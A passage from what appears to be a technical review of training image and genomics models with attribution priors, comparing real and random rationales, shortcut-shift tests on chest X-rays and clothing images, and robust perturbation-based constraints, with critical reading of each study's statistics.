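The content of the graph probably did matter, although Erion and colleagues do not report a direct test of the real graph against the random one. A significant result for one graph and a non-significant result for the other do not prove that the two differ. But if the scores varied about equally in all three groups, the difference between the real and random graphs would have a t statistic of at least 3.59 − 1.25 = 2.34, which corresponds to a p-value of about 0.03.

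The experiment also included something close to a matched-supervision control, a graph convolutional network, which builds the graph into its layers instead of penalising attributions. It did worse than the network with the graph penalty (t = 3.30, p = 0.004), but it may have been a weak competitor because limited memory allowed only one graph layer. Applying the real graph to gradients instead of expected gradients did not significantly improve on an ordinary network, so the right content was not enough without a suitable attribution method.

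These p-values measure variation between retrainings, so they make a lucky starting point an unlikely explanation. They give little evidence about how the result would hold in a different group of patients, and the test group was only about 44 people, a fifth of the 218 patients. The random graph was also a weak control. Real gene networks have clusters and a few genes with very many links, and scattering the connections at random destroys both. Genes in a cluster often rise and fall together, so spreading attribution among them might help even without knowledge of their biology. A graph built only from correlations in the training data would test this.

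*Sparsity is All You Need* (2025) later reported a less favourable result for biological knowledge. It examined networks whose connections follow known biological pathways, which leaves out most possible connections. These networks performed as well as or worse than networks with the same number of connections placed at random. When the researchers varied the share of missing connections from 60% to 99%, the level taken from biology was no better than the best alternative, and sometimes significantly worse. This does not contradict the leukaemia result, because here the prior determined which units were connected and did not act on attributions. But it does show that researchers can easily mistake a benefit of sparsity for a benefit of biological knowledge.

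### Random cues for questions about pictures

The best-known negative result comes from visual question answering, where a model answers questions about a photograph. Such models often guess from the question alone. If the answer to a certain type of question is usually "no" in training, a model can do well by saying "no" without using the photograph. The VQA-CPv2 data set penalises this guessing by changing how often each answer occurs from training to testing.

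Two methods, HINT and SCR, had improved accuracy on this test by 8 to 10 percentage points. Both use cues from people about which regions of a picture matter. HINT penalises a model when its gradients rank the regions differently from how people do. SCR penalises it when the correct answer is more sensitive to an unimportant region than to an important one. The obvious explanation for the improvement was that the models had learned to use the right regions.

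Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, repeated the training with three control priors. The first inverted the human importance scores, the second gave each region a fixed random score, and the third drew new random scores every epoch. The table shows the average test accuracy over five runs. The same model without a prior scored 40.1%.

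| Cues | HINT | SCR |
|---|---|---|
| From people | 48.2% | 49.1% |
| Inverted | 48.0% | 49.2% |
| Random, fixed | 48.1% | 49.1% |
| Random, redrawn every epoch | 48.1% | 49.2% |

None of the differences between cues was statistically significant. A study can miss a real effect, so the sizes of the differences are more convincing than the p-values. No control differed from the human cues by more than 0.2 points, while the gain over the model without cues was at least 7.9 points. A model can't learn where to look from cues that change in every epoch.

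The gain seems to have come from the model forgetting which answers were common in training. Suppose 70% of the answers to yes/no questions are "no" in training and 30% are "no" in the test. A model that always says "no" scores 70% in training and 30% in the test, while one that guesses at random scores 50% on both. Random guessing therefore scores 20 points lower in training and 20 points higher in the test, even though neither model uses the picture.

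The results of Shrestha and colleagues fit this account. Training accuracy fell from 84.0% to between 69.6% and 75.9%. Test accuracy on yes/no questions rose from 41.1% to 65.2% with HINT's human cues and to 74.7% with SCR's random ones. On number questions, which require a model to find and count objects, accuracy stayed close to 12.0%. On a related data set without the change in answers, all of the cues lowered accuracy, from 64.4% to between 59.1% and 61.5%. Shrestha and colleagues then dropped the cues and, alongside ordinary training, trained the model to give every possible answer a score of zero on 1% of the training examples. This model scored 48.9%.

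Human cues brought HINT's attributions slightly closer to human judgments, but accuracy did not track the change. The rank correlation between the model's sensitivity and people's scores was 0.10 with human cues, 0.05 to 0.06 with random ones and 0.01 with none. Even with human cues, the most sensitive region was among the three most relevant in only about 30% of HINT's correct answers and 20% of SCR's.

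This is strong evidence that the human cues did not cause these two methods' gains on this test. It is weaker evidence about human cues in general, because almost anything that weakens a model's learned tendencies raises its score on the test. Human attention maps were also available for only 9% of the data, which limited what HINT could learn from them.

Ying, Hase and Bansal (2022) responded with *VisFIS*, a method that did pass the random-cue test. It improved accuracy by up to 4.7 points on questions with a changed distribution of answers, and random annotations did not produce the improvement. VisFIS includes two penalties on attributions, but it also trains the model to answer from the important regions alone and to be uncertain when it sees only the unimportant ones. These last two objectives use the annotations without using attributions. The random control therefore shows that the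 annotations mattered, but not whether the attribution penalties did. Ying and colleagues also found that predictions were more accurate when explanations were both plausible and faithful, but not when they were only plausible.

### Stress fields and wrong corners

In engineering, physical theory can supply the real prior, and a wrong one is easy to design. Talies, Breitbarth and Melching (2026), in *Trustworthy AI-based crack-tip segmentation using domain-guided explanations*, trained networks to find the tip of a growing crack in an aluminium sheet. The input is a map of how far each point on the surface has moved under load, and the network marks the pixels it classifies as the tip. Unguided networks often rely on data along the crack path, where the measurements contain errors. Fracture mechanics predicts that the useful information is in the high-stress field around the tip.

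The penalty compared a network's Grad-CAM++ map, a variant of Grad-CAM, with a target map. Talies and colleagues trained ten networks with each of four targets and ten with none. One physical target was binary, with a value of 1 where the calculated stress exceeded 162 megapascals and 0 elsewhere. The other physical target was graded, fading to 0 at 75 megapascals. One misleading target was a square in the bottom-right corner, and the other covered both right-hand corners and faded with distance.

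| Target | Validation loss | Reliability on the hardest new data | Deletion score, before and after guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary stress field | 0.67 | 0.94 | 0.51, 0.36 |
| Graded stress field | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.47, 0.31 |
| Square in one corner | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.47, 0.59 |
| Both right-hand corners | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.52, 0.55 |
| None | 0.72 | 0.86 | 0.60, 0.60 |

The validation loss is 1 minus a measure of overlap between the marked pixels and the true tip, so lower is better. The values look poor partly because the targets are tiny. The networks trained on tips of 5 by 5 pixels, but the tips in the validation data were 3 by 3, so even a perfectly centred 5 by 5 patch would have a loss of 1 − 18/34, or 0.47.

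Training with the physical targets gave a lower loss than training with the misleading targets (p < 0.00001) or with no guidance (p = 0.0001). The misleading targets matched or slightly beat no guidance, but their combined advantage was not significant (p = 0.105). Talies and colleagues suggest that any target away from the crack's path steers the network away from the measurement errors along that path. If so, the misleading corner targets still gave the network some correct information about where not to look, so they were not a pure test of regularisation.

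The results on new data are less consistent. Reliability is the share of measurements in which the network marks exactly one connected patch. It can be computed without labels, but a network that marks one patch in the wrong place still gets full credit. On the easier of two new data sets, every group scored 0.97 or 0.98. On the harder one, with 102 measurements, the binary stress field scored 0.94, but the graded version of the same physics scored only 0.67, below both misleading targets and no guidance. Its ten networks varied widely (standard deviation 0.28). Taken together, the physical targets were not significantly more reliable than no guidance (p = 0.38).

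The binary target alone was more reliable than no guidance (p = 0.015). However, Talies and colleagues chose it for follow-up tests because it performed best, then compared it with four alternatives. A standard correction for four tests lowers the significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.0125, which this p-value slightly exceeds.

The data are also limited, with 166 measurements each for training and validation, taken from the two sides of the same crack experiment. Talies and colleagues kept each network from the epoch with the lowest validation loss and then reported that loss, which makes every result look better than it would on untouched data. They argue that the comparison is still fair because they applied the same rule to every group, but this is true only if the loss fluctuates about equally in each group, since a network whose loss fluctuates more will reach a lower minimum by chance.

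Unlike the corner targets, the physical targets also contain the correct answer, the location of the crack tip. Talies and colleagues used one representative stress field for all measurements and positioned it using the crack tip that people had marked, so the target repeats that location over a larger area. A plain disc around the tip would give the same location without the physics. Until someone trains networks with such a disc, it is unclear whether the lower loss comes from fracture mechanics or just from a broader hint about where the tip is.

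The deletion test covers pixels with noise, and a lower score means a more faithful map. The maps became more faithful with the physical targets and less faithful with the misleading ones. Training can thus push a map towards a corner without making the network depend on that corner to the same degree. A prior that fits the task seems to reduce this gap between what the map highlights and what the network uses.

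### The same masks without an attribution loss

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Where Not to Learn*, made the most direct comparison between attribution penalties and other uses of the same annotations. Their penalty relies on a search for small sets of regions that support the prediction. The software divides a picture into 50 regions and scores any set S of them by

F(S) = p(y | only S is visible) + 1 − p(y | S is hidden)

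where p(y | …) is the network's probability for the correct class. A set scores close to 2 if it is enough for the prediction and the rest of the picture is useless without it. The search picks the region with the highest score, then repeatedly adds the region that raises the score most. It stops after ten regions, or earlier if the visible ones give a probability above 0.8.

The deviation loss applies if the first region lies outside the mask, and equals that region's score, F({v₁}). The redundancy loss looks at the later regions. For each one outside the mask, it adds

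max(0, F(Sᵣ) − F(Sᵣ₋₁))

where Sᵣ contains the first r regions. A region that adds nothing to the prediction therefore costs nothing, even if it lies outside the mask.

For the X-ray classifier, suppose the search picks the hospital's token first. The token alone gives a probability of 0.7, and hiding it leaves 0.4, so its score is 0.7 + (1 − 0.4) = 1.3, which is also the deviation loss. Adding the heart raises the score to 1.55 but adds no loss, because the heart is inside the mask. Adding part of the shoulder raises the score to 1.70, for a redundancy loss of 0.15. Chen and colleagues weight each loss by 0.5, so the total penalty is 0.725. They apply it every tenth training step, and only to images the network classifies correctly with a probability above 0.75.

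Because the score depends on hiding regions, this penalty can detect a token whose gradient is zero. But training with the penalty also resembles training on altered pictures. To lower the token's score, the network has to become less confident when it is given only the token and more confident when the token is hidden. Part of any benefit could therefore come from training on partly hidden pictures, regardless of how the attributions change.

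Chen and colleagues used two matched-supervision controls. One randomly replaced the background outside the mask with a uniform colour, and the other pasted the object onto the background of another picture. The table gives the percentage of ordinary validation pictures that three networks (CLIP, ViT and ResNet-101) classified correctly on two sets of everyday photographs, averaged over three runs.

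| Data and network | No masks | Background removed | Background swapped | Attribution loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency-Bench, CLIP | 61.61 | 64.35 | 64.78 | 65.43 |
| Saliency-Bench, ViT | 53.82 | 57.45 | 58.76 | 58.06 |
| Saliency-Bench, ResNet-101 | 41.16 | 56.29 | 55.91 | 55.90 |
| ImageNet-S, CLIP | 79.05 | 80.05 | 80.62 | 79.84 |
| ImageNet-S, ViT | 79.05 | 76.94 | 74.89 | 79.44 |
| ImageNet-S, ResNet-101 | 70.30 | 70.76 | 69.13 | 73.14 |
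| Average | 64.17 | 67.64 | 67.35 | 68.64 |

The attribution loss has the highest average but is best in only three of the six comparisons. On average, it gains about 4.5 points over training without masks, and removing the background gains about 3.5. Removing the background therefore achieves more than three quarters of the improvement without any attributions, though this share depends heavily on one network, ResNet-101 on Saliency-Bench, which did very badly without masks.

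The advantage over the controls comes from two rows, both on ImageNet-S. With ViT, the attribution loss beats the better control by 2.5 points but plain training by only 0.4, so most of the gap exists because altering the backgrounds made the network worse. ResNet-101 is the clearest success, with 2.8 points over plain training and 2.4 over the better control. On Saliency-Bench, the attribution loss and swapped backgrounds have practically the same average.

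Chen and colleagues also tested a model that operates a phone by looking at the screen and choosing where to tap. It hit the right button in 84.61% of tasks after ordinary training, 86.15% when training hid or blurred the rest of the screen, 87.69% with a reward for correct taps and 89.23% with the attribution loss. These percentages correspond to 55, 56, 57 and 58 out of 65, so if the test had 65 tasks, each method got only one more right than the previous one. Chen and colleagues trained each version once and present the result as preliminary.

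The six comparisons with photographs show that access to masks, used in these two ways, does not explain the whole average gain. None of them includes a network trained with random masks, so they cannot show how much of the gain depends on the masks being correct.

### Why the studies disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from the tests. On VQA-CPv2, a model scores higher if it relies less on how often each answer occurred in training, so a random penalty can help as much as a real one. The leukaemia test had no such effect, and the random graph did not help there. Chen's validation pictures resemble the training pictures, so a background that usually accompanies an object remains useful, and a control that removes it can lower accuracy. The ranking can reverse when a shortcut stops predicting the label. Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, found average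 gains of up to 4.8 points from using masks to alter the training pictures and at most 1.6 from attribution penalties.

The priors also differ in how much information they add beyond the labels. The gene network summarises many experiments on other data, which is valuable when a model has to learn about thousands of genes from 218 patients. The stress field adds a general fact about cracks, but its position repeats information already in the label. A mask of a dog adds the dog's location, but a developer can teach a network most of that by changing the background.

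Finally, the content of a prior can only matter if the penalty moves the network's attributions towards that prior during training. In the question-answering experiment, the attributions barely moved towards the human cues, so the experiment tested the penalty's side effects more than the value of the cues. A comparison between a real and a random prior is therefore hard to interpret unless the researchers also report how closely each network followed its prior after training.

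## Does a model that matches the prior also change its decisions?

Even if the X-ray classifier's attributions fall almost entirely on the heart after training with heart masks, the developer still has to find out whether the hospital's token affects the diagnosis. The usual test is a shortcut shift, which removes or reverses the link between the shortcut and the label. If the classifier depends on the shortcut, its accuracy will fall.

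### X-ray tests with a reversed shortcut

Viviano and colleagues built two such tests from real chest X-rays. In the first, networks had to recognise an enlarged heart in X-rays from two collections, the NIH's and PadChest. In training, 90% of the enlarged hearts came from PadChest and 90% of the normal ones from the NIH. The test set reversed these proportions. The prior was a circular mask that excluded the edges of the image, where the two collections looked different. In the second, networks had to recognise pneumonia. The shortcut was the direction of the X-ray beam through the chest, and the prior consisted of boxes experts had drawn around the disease.

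A reversed shortcut is a severe test. In the heart task, a rule based only on the collection's name would have an AUC of 0.90 on the training films and 0.10 on the test films. An AUC below 0.5 means a network usually ranks healthy patients above sick ones.

Viviano and colleagues compared an unguided network with five ways of using the masks:

- Masked training shuffles the pixels outside the mask in every training film. The test films are whole.
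- Activation matching penalises the distance between the network's internal representations of the whole film and the masked film.
- Adversarial matching trains a second network to tell the two representations apart, and trains the classifier to prevent it.
- GradMask penalises the gradient, outside the mask, of the difference between the two class scores.
- The Ross penalty is the gradient penalty on log probabilities that Ross and colleagues introduced.

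The table shows averages over ten training runs. The IoU compares the mask with a map of input gradients on the reversed test.

| Training | Heart: AUC, reversed | Heart: IoU | Heart: AUC, no shortcut | Pneumonia: AUC, reversed | Pneumonia: IoU | Pneumonia: AUC, no shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unguided | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.93 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.76 |
| Masked training | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.07 | 0.50 |
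| Activation matching | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.08 | 0.60 |
| Adversarial matching | 0.68 | 0.36 | 0.92 | 0.62 | 0.10 | 0.65 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.94 | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.75 |
| Ross penalty | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.93 | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.75 |

Overlap with the mask was not a good guide to behaviour in either task, since the networks with the highest IoU did not have the highest AUC. In the heart task, masked training gave the best AUC with slightly less overlap than no guidance. In the pneumonia task, activation matching raised the AUC from 0.20 to 0.68 while the overlap fell. The overlap also fell when Viviano and colleagues measured it using integrated gradients or by hiding parts of the film. GradMask had the best overlap in the pneumonia task, but its AUC was no better than chance.

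The pneumonia results are stronger evidence than the heart results. The gain from activation matching on pneumonia is many times larger than the variation between runs, while the gains from masked training and GradMask on the heart task are only about twice their standard errors.

The Ross penalty may have performed poorly for a mathematical reason. With two classes, it penalises the gradient of log p + log(1 − p), where p is the probability of disease. This gradient equals (1 − 2p) times the gradient of the log-odds, so the penalty is zero when p is 0.5, however strongly the shortcut affects the log-odds. GradMask avoids this problem by penalising the gradient of the log-odds directly. Viviano and colleagues did not test whether this problem explains the difference in results.

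When the training data contained no shortcut, several methods made the model perform worse. Masked training reduced the pneumonia AUC from 0.76 to 0.50, and activation matching reduced the heart AUC from 0.93 to 0.63. The two gradient penalties had almost no effect. Tuning may explain some of the drop, since Viviano and colleagues chose the settings using a single random seed, and the AUC of activation matching then varied widely between runs (standard deviation 0.20). Tuning also made the reversed tests easier than they would be in practice, because the tuning films had the same reversed shortcut as the test films. A hospital would not normally have such films before the shift happened.

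Overlap and AUC rose together on an artificial task, where a small box in a corner of the picture revealed the answer, but this link disappeared with real films. Viviano and colleagues suggest that networks can learn features inside the mask that also respond to things outside it, and that confounders inside the mask remain available to the network. They also caution that they used small samples and large shifts.

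GradMask's AUC of 0.49 on pneumonia is hard to interpret. The network may have stopped using the shortcut and learned nothing about pneumonia, or it may use both the shortcut and real evidence of pneumonia, with the reversed shortcut cancelling out the real evidence. A tester has to give the network each kind of evidence separately to tell which explanation is right.

### Testing the object and the shortcut separately

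Dembinsky and colleagues did this with artificial pictures of ten types of clothing pasted onto photographs. They planted three kinds of shortcut: a coloured square in the top left corner, a background category matched to the type of clothing, and a colour cast over the whole picture. In training, the shortcut matched the correct class with probability 0.5, 0.8 or 0.95. In the shifted test, it matched with probability 0.1, which is chance level for ten classes. If the training probability was 0.95, a network that used only the shortcut would score 95% on pictures like the training set and 10% on the shifted ones, while a network that used only the clothing would score the same on both.

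They trained two architectures, a ResNet18 from scratch and a vision transformer that had already learned from other photographs. The rationale was the outline of the clothing, and they used it in four ways, adapted from VisFIS:

- Sufficiency also trains the network to give the right answer when it sees only the clothing on a plain background.
- Uncertainty trains it to give every class the same probability when the clothing is hidden.
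- Invariance penalises the share of the attribution that falls outside the clothing.
- Alignment penalises differences between the attribution map and the outline.

The first two change the training pictures, while the last two are attribution penalties. The average gain of 4.8 points mentioned earlier came from Sufficiency on the shifted test, while the attribution penalties gained at most 1.6 points. These are averages, and the gains varied widely between settings. Weak shortcuts left little to correct, and the clearest gains came from Sufficiency with the square and with strongly predictive backgrounds. Keeping only the clothing removes both shortcuts. It doesn't remove a colour cast, which also covers the clothing, and there Sufficiency's gains were smaller and less reliable. Uncertainty rarely helped with any shortcut.

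Combining all four objectives helped with some of the squares, but the benefits were not additive, and accuracy often fell on pictures where the shortcut still worked. This loss is expected when a network stops using the shortcut.

These gains are somewhat inflated, because Dembinsky and colleagues chose each objective's weight based on accuracy on the shifted test itself. Every objective had this advantage, so the comparison between them is more reliable than the individual numbers.

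To find out what the networks relied on, they made two more sets of pictures. The foreground-only pictures show the clothing on a uniform background of average colour. The shortcut-only pictures show the square, the photograph or the colour cast without the clothing, and the shortcut always matches the class. For photographs, they filled the area of the clothing in a way that did not reveal its shape. They then calculated

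Φ = accuracy on foreground-only pictures − accuracy on shortcut-only pictures

A network that scores 40% with only the clothing and 90% with only the shortcut has a Φ of −50 points. If guidance raises Φ to −10, the network may now score 60% and 70% because it has become better at recognising clothing, or 40% and 50% because it has only become worse at using the shortcut. Interpreting Φ therefore requires both accuracies.

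Without guidance, the ResNet18 networks trained with a square did better with the square alone than with the clothing alone, even when the square matched the class only half the time. Networks trained with backgrounds or colour casts depended mainly on the shortcut only when it was highly predictive. Sufficiency produced the most reliable shift towards the clothing, mostly in settings where it also improved accuracy on the shifted test. Invariance and Alignment had smaller and less consistent effects.

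However, the foreground-only test favours Sufficiency because Sufficiency trains on almost the same kind of picture, including the same average background colour. Some of the improvement may come only from the network getting used to plain backgrounds. The accuracy gains on the shifted test, where the clothing still appears on photographs, are better evidence that the network's decisions changed.

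Testing a model on isolated evidence cannot replace testing it on a changed distribution either. Ying and colleagues measured how well models answered questions from the important regions alone, how uncertain they were without those regions, and how stable their answers were when unimportant regions changed. None of these measures predicted accuracy on a changed distribution better than ordinary accuracy did.

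### More plausible maps, but not always more faithful ones

The attribution penalties changed the maps much more than the decisions. Across six attribution methods, Dembinsky and colleagues found that the penalties raised the share of importance inside the clothing by up to 14 percentage points on average. The gains were clearest for input gradients, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients, and weaker and less consistent for LIME, SHAP and occlusion, which hides one part of the picture at a time.

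If the networks had stopped using the shortcut, maps from all six methods should have moved towards the clothing. But maps from the last three methods, which measure how the output changes when parts of the picture are removed, improved less. This suggests that the penalties, which acted on input gradients, changed those gradients more than the networks' reliance on the shortcut.

For fidelity, Dembinsky and colleagues used a version of the deletion test that removes pixels in both directions, once starting with the most important and once with the least important:

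DDS = Σᵢ (Lᵢ − Mᵢ) · ((n − i + 1)/n)³

Here n is the number of steps. Mᵢ is 1 if the network still predicts its original class after i steps of deleting the most important pixels, and 0 if not. Lᵢ is the same for the least important pixels. A faithful map should make M fall early and L fall late, and the cubed factor gives the early steps most of the weight.

Fidelity did not improve when the networks' behaviour did. With a background shortcut of strength 0.95, Sufficiency made the ResNet18 networks more accurate on the shifted test and more reliant on the clothing, but DDS fell for all six attribution methods. When the shortcut was a square of the same strength, the combined objective improved accuracy and plausibility and increased reliance on the clothing, but DDS again fell across methods.

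Dembinsky and colleagues suggest that guidance can change the attribution map more than it changes what the network relies on. In the toy network 0.2h + 0.7t, before guidance, 78% of the score for an enlarged heart at Mount Sinai comes from the token, and a faithful map puts 78% of the attribution there. Suppose guidance makes the network rely equally on the heart and the token, but its gradient map puts 90% of the attribution on the heart because the gradient misses the token's effect in a flat region of the function. The network is better than before, and its map is more plausible but less faithful.

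This explanation fits attribution penalties better than Sufficiency, which does not train the maps. The spread of the evidence may also be a cause. With 20 steps, a perfect map of a network that depends on one small square can reach the maximum DDS of about 5.5, because the network can lose its original prediction at the first step. Another network might use the whole garment and change its prediction only at the fifth step. If deleting the least important pixels leaves its prediction unchanged almost to the end, a perfect map of it scores only about 2.3, even though a developer would want this network. A change in DDS after guidance can therefore reflect a change in the kind of evidence the network uses as well as a change in the quality of the map.

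### When overlap becomes the training target

For an unguided network, overlap between its attributions and the rationale is at least an independent observation, because training did not directly reward it. An attribution prior adds that reward. In the clothing experiment, the Invariance penalty is the share of the attribution outside the outline, which equals 1 minus the importance mass for the same map. Judging a network trained with this penalty by its importance mass therefore measures the training objective again on new pictures.

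The result is still a useful check that the penalty worked and that its effect extends beyond the training images. But training would produce a high overlap whether the network had dropped the shortcut or only flattened its gradients around it, so we can't use the overlap to tell which happened.

Dembinsky and colleagues describe this as a case of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people optimise for it. Their results agree with earlier work on manipulated attribution maps, which showed that explanations can change without the model's behaviour changing to match.

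Evaluating with a different attribution method makes the evidence more independent, but not fully independent. A penalty on input gradients, for example, can also change integrated gradients, which are computed from them. A new set of masks helps detect careless annotation, but not a network that produces the expected map for the wrong reason. Behavioural tests can be circular in the same way, as with Sufficiency and the foreground-only pictures. A shifted test avoids this if the developer keeps the shifted data out of both training and tuning.

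Attribution penalties may still work. Dembinsky and colleagues accept that they can be useful when the rationale has a causal basis, and cite the stress fields around cracks as an example. They also tested only penalties on input gradients, and only on artificial pictures.

### Constraints that hold around the input

One reply is that the penalties failed because they were too weak. A network can satisfy a gradient penalty at every training example and still respond to the shortcut. Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023), in *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*, proved a version of this for Gaussian processes, a family of smooth random functions. Even if the gradient with respect to an irrelevant feature is zero at every training point, the output can change as that feature moves away from those points. The change is small only if the function is very smooth, which also weakens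 its response to real evidence. In a two-feature demonstration, a network trained with the Ross penalty had a decision boundary that was nearly vertical at every training point, as it should have been, but curved between them.

Heo and colleagues therefore train the network to give the right answer when the irrelevant features change:

minimise Σ [ ℓ(f(x), y) + α · max over ‖ε‖∞ ≤ κ of ℓ(f(x + ε ⊙ m), y) ]

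Here ℓ is the task loss, and the mask m is 1 for irrelevant features and 0 for the rest, so the change ε affects only the irrelevant ones. The number κ limits how far each feature can move, and α sets the weight of this second term.

The earlier example of the token's brightness shows why the range matters. The output was min(1, max(0, x − 0.5)), and the brightness x was either 0 or 2 in every film. With κ = 0.4, a search around x = 2 covers brightness from 1.6 to 2.4 and also finds no change in the output. With κ = 1, the search reaches x = 1, where the output has fallen from 1 to 0.5. κ has to be 2 for the search to cover complete removal of the token, at x = 0.

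Finding the worst change exactly is too hard for most networks, so Heo and colleagues tried random noise, an adversarial search that follows the gradient towards a higher loss, and interval bounds. Interval bounds give a range that contains every possible output. In the example with κ = 1, x lies between 1 and 3, so x − 0.5 lies between 0.5 and 2.5, and the output lies between 0.5 and 1. This method cannot miss a harmful change, but it works badly in large networks.

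These methods also work less well when the shortcut covers many pixels. Heo and colleagues analysed a linear model with D irrelevant features that all equal the label y in training, and one relevant feature that equals y plus noise of variance 1/K. After training with random noise on the irrelevant features, their total weight is D/(D + K). With K = 10, this is 50% for 10 irrelevant features and 99% for 990. The weight grows with D because the model can average the irrelevant features, which cancels out the added noise. For this reason, they also combined their methods with the Ross penalty.

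Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, applied the same idea to the attributions themselves. Their method, R4, replaces the gradient at the training example with the largest gradient nearby:

penalty = λ · max over ‖ξ‖ ≤ ε of ‖m ⊙ ∇f(x + m ⊙ ξ)‖

If this gradient never exceeds δ within a distance ε of x, changing the irrelevant features by up to ε can change the output by at most δε. A small enough penalty therefore guarantees stable behaviour within that range, which a small gradient at a single point does not. However, Ghitu and colleagues approximate the maximum with formulas that measure how much the gradient changes from its value at x. For a linear network such as 0.2h + 0.7t, that change is zero even though the network depends on the token. A developer would need to make sure the penalty also includes the gradient's size.

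Both studies measured behaviour. The table gives each network's percentage accuracy on the group of examples where it did worst. The interval-bound column also includes the Ross penalty, and the last column is R4 with interval bounds.

| Data and year of study | No guidance | Ross penalty | Interval bounds on the output | R4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits with decoys, 2023 | 10.5 | 46.2 | 95.0 | – |
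| Plant disease, 2023 | 54.8 | 68.2 | 80.1 | – |
| Skin cancer, 2023 | 55.9 | 60.2 | 65.2 | – |
| Digits with decoys, 2025 | 22.4 | 85.4 | 88.1 | 94.7 |
| Plant disease, 2025 | 52.5 | 64.8 | 76.0 | 82.3 |
| Skin cancer, 2025 | 51.7 | 63.0 | 70.9 | 71.5 |

The digits provide a true shortcut shift. In the 2023 version, half of each picture was a coloured decoy that revealed the label in training but pointed to a different label in the test. The same study's plant test replaced the background with a single average colour, because no pictures from outside the laboratory were available. This result shows that a network can manage without the background, but not how well it would perform in a field.

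The skin pictures contain coloured patches in about half of the non-cancerous cases and in none of the cancerous ones. In Heo and colleagues' results, the method with the highest worst-group accuracy combined adversarial search with the Ross penalty. It raised accuracy on non-cancerous pictures without a patch from 55.9% to 69.6%, but lowered accuracy on cancers from 79.6% to 70.4%, so the network missed about 30% of cancers instead of 20%. The fair comparison uses only pictures without a patch, because the patch cannot help to separate the two classes there. Averaged over the two classes, accuracy on these pictures rose from 67.8% to 70.0% with the combined method and fell to 65.2% with the Ross penalty alone. Most of the combined method's improvement in the worst group therefore came from classifying fewer pictures as cancer, not from recognising cancer better.

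R4's advantage on the skin pictures is also uncertain. The 71.5% in the table has a standard deviation of 9.2 points across runs. A version that samples random changes reached 78.2%, with a standard deviation of 4.5 points.

These results only partly contradict Dembinsky and colleagues. Heo and colleagues' methods train on altered inputs, or on bounds over them, so their success supports the view that changing the available evidence works better than penalising attributions. R4 is a counterexample because it constrains attributions and improved accuracy under a shift. However, its masks marked known shortcuts, and the clearest tests used planted decoys. A developer who knows the shortcut that precisely could also remove it from the training images, and neither study's results in the table include this simpler alternative.

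### Two other positive results from 2025

Tao and Shokri (2025), in *Machine Learning from Explanations*, train a network on rationales without using attribution maps. Their method alternates between ordinary training on the labels and a second step in which the network processes the whole image and a version that shows only the rationale. The second step adjusts an extra layer so that the internal features of the whole image resemble those of the rationale. This is close to activation matching, except that the second step changes only the extra layer.

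Tao and Shokri tested behaviour unusually directly. They trained networks to recognise whether a triangle points up or down, then tested them on pentagons cut from the middle of triangles, where the same rule applies. With 50 training pictures, average accuracy on the pentagons was 71.3% without rationales, 59.6% with the Ross penalty and 83.3% with their own method. They also trained networks to tell drawings of foxes with triangular heads from cats with round ones, then tested them on the heads alone. With 100 training pictures, average accuracy was 62.3% without rationales, 60.6% with the Ross penalty and 81.3% with their method. Their method lost its advantage with 1,000 training pictures when only a tenth of them were foxes. In another test, they added coloured or plain squares to the training pictures, and their method had the highest accuracy on test pictures without the squares.

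This is good evidence that the networks' decisions changed. But the datasets were small, the shapes were simple, and the only photographs were of two similar bird species. The rationales were very informative, marking only the tip of a fox's head or the curve of a cat's head. Training on the marked regions alone might have worked equally well, but Tao and Shokri did not include that control. They note that when developers know the shortcut, removing it from the data is simpler and more effective than penalising it.

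Hong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From Attribution to Action*, also report better accuracy, but their method, ALIGN, uses a second network to learn a mask for each picture instead of using an expert's rationale. A penalty pushes the classifier's Grad-CAM map towards this mask. A mask scores well if the classifier is confident when given only the region the mask selects and unsure when given only the rest. So if the classifier relies on a shortcut, a mask that includes the shortcut will score well.

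Hong and colleagues trained classifiers on each of four collections of photographs and tested them on the other three. ALIGN was more accurate than training without guidance in 8 of the 12 combinations and less accurate in 4. The changes ranged from a loss of 7.6 points to a gain of 6.6, with an average gain of 1.3. This tests behaviour on new data, but the collections differ in many ways at once, and they did not isolate any known shortcut.

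One of the paper's comparisons casts doubt on the role of the mask. Replacing the learned mask with pixel brightness gave 86.90% accuracy on one collection, compared with 86.91% for the learned mask and 85.61% without a mask. On the other three collections, the learned mask outperformed brightness by 0.1 to 2.4 points. Brightness does not indicate where the object is, so at least on the first collection, the gain in accuracy does not show that the classifier had learned to use the right evidence.

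## What can be validated in medical imaging?

The developer of the X-ray classifier can use several public collections that record where doctors see disease. The most useful for judging attribution maps is CheXlocalize, which Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2022) built for *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*. Two radiologists outlined ten findings on X-rays from Stanford Hospital. Three other radiologists outlined the same findings on the test X-rays and marked the most representative point of each.

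Comparing the second group with the first shows how closely one expert matches another, which is a fairer standard for a map than perfection. The two groups' outlines agreed best for enlarged hearts, but even there the average IoU was only 0.72. They agreed better on points. *Beyond Diagnosis* (Gosai, Kavishwar and colleagues, 2025) reports that the second group's point fell inside the first group's outline 80.1% of the time, averaged over nine findings.

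| Collection | Annotators | Size | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| CheXlocalize, outlines | Two radiologists, then three others on the test films | 234 validation and 668 test films | Measured, as above |
| NIH boxes | One radiologist per box | 984 boxes on 880 films, eight findings | Unknown |
| RSNA pneumonia boxes | Radiologists, usually one per film | 30,000 NIH films | Unknown for most films |
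| VinDr-CXR boxes | Radiologists; a consensus of five for the test set | 18,000 films, 22 findings | Hidden by the consensus in the test set |
| EGD-CXR, eye tracking | One radiologist | 1,083 films | Unknown |
| REFLACX, eye tracking | Five radiologists | 2,616 films | Measurable on the 109 films that all five read |
| ISIC 2018, outlines of skin lesions | Dermatologists reviewed every outline | 2,594 training pictures | Unknown, with one outline per picture |

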